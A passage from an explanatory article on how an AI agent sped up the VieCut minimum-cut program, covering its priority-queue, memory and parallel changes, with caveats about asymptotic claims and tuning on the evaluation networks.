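| Artificial networks from the DIMACS challenge | 33 | 6.26 | 127 |
| All | 53 | 3.44 | 21.5 |

The figures for 32 threads leave out four artificial networks that the old version couldn't solve at all, even with a terabyte of memory.

The biggest single gain on one thread came from changing the priority queue in VieCut. The program repeatedly retrieves the point with the highest priority, and its queue had a separate bucket for every possible priority, up to the weight of the best cut found so far. This works well when cuts are small, but one artificial network has a minimum cut of 160 million and only 8,000 points, so the program set up a queue of about 200 gigabytes in every round. The agent made VieCut switch to a binary heap, whose size depends on the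 number of points, when the cut is very large. The time for that network fell from 215 seconds to 3.5.

This gain is asymptotic only in the weight of the cut, so a tester who added more points but kept the cut small would never see it. The change needed no new algorithm, since binary heaps are standard and VieCut already contained one.

The edit behind the next large gain affected time and memory differently. In each round, VieCut looks for points that it can safely merge. On most networks, a round merges a fixed share of the points, so the number of rounds grows like log n. On the DIMACS networks, a round may merge just one pair, and the program then needs about n rounds. The old version copied the network in every round and kept all the copies, which it needed only if the user asked which points were on each side of the cut.

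The agent changed the program to merge points within a single copy. For these networks, with n points and m links, this reduces memory growth from n × m to about n + m. But each round still searches all the links, so the total running time on these networks probably stays in the same class, and the measured speedups of 1.277 and 1.216 from this change may be constant-factor gains. Bader and colleagues say that the largest improvements remove asymptotic bottlenecks. This is true for the queue and for memory, but may overstate the improvement in running time here.

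Many of the other changes plainly improved only the constant factor. Storing flags as whole bytes instead of single bits, and looking up a position once instead of twice, saved between one and five percent each. Shrinking the record for each link from 40 bytes to 24 gave a speedup of 1.131 on 32 threads. Dividing the merging work differently, so that the threads no longer waited for one another, gave a speedup of 1.294.

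One of the parallel changes illustrates Shetty and colleagues' concern about geometric means. The agent removed a preliminary step for networks with fewer than 10,000 points, because that step kept 31 of the 32 threads idle. The running time on one network fell from 22.6 seconds to 0.58, and the geometric mean improved by a factor of 1.474. Runs on several dense networks became about five percent slower, because they now started without a good first estimate. The change was clearly worthwhile for this collection, but someone who works only with dense networks would be slightly worse off.

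Unlike the agents in the benchmarks, this agent could test every change on 53 networks that differed in size, structure and cut weight, and it kept a record of its failed attempts. It was also a newer model than any in GSO or SWE-fficiency. The study can't show which of these advantages made the difference, because it didn't compare the agent with another model or try a smaller set of networks.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of networks. Most of the artificial networks are worst cases for this kind of algorithm. Bader and colleagues enlarged them until they took seconds or minutes to solve, then kept the three slowest of each family. On real networks, the kind for which people had already tuned the program, the gain on one thread was only 28%. The agent also tuned the program on the same 53 networks used to measure the reported speedups. A queue that no longer grows with the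 weight of the cut should help on any network with a very heavy cut, but the exact points where the program switches methods may suit these 53 networks better than others.
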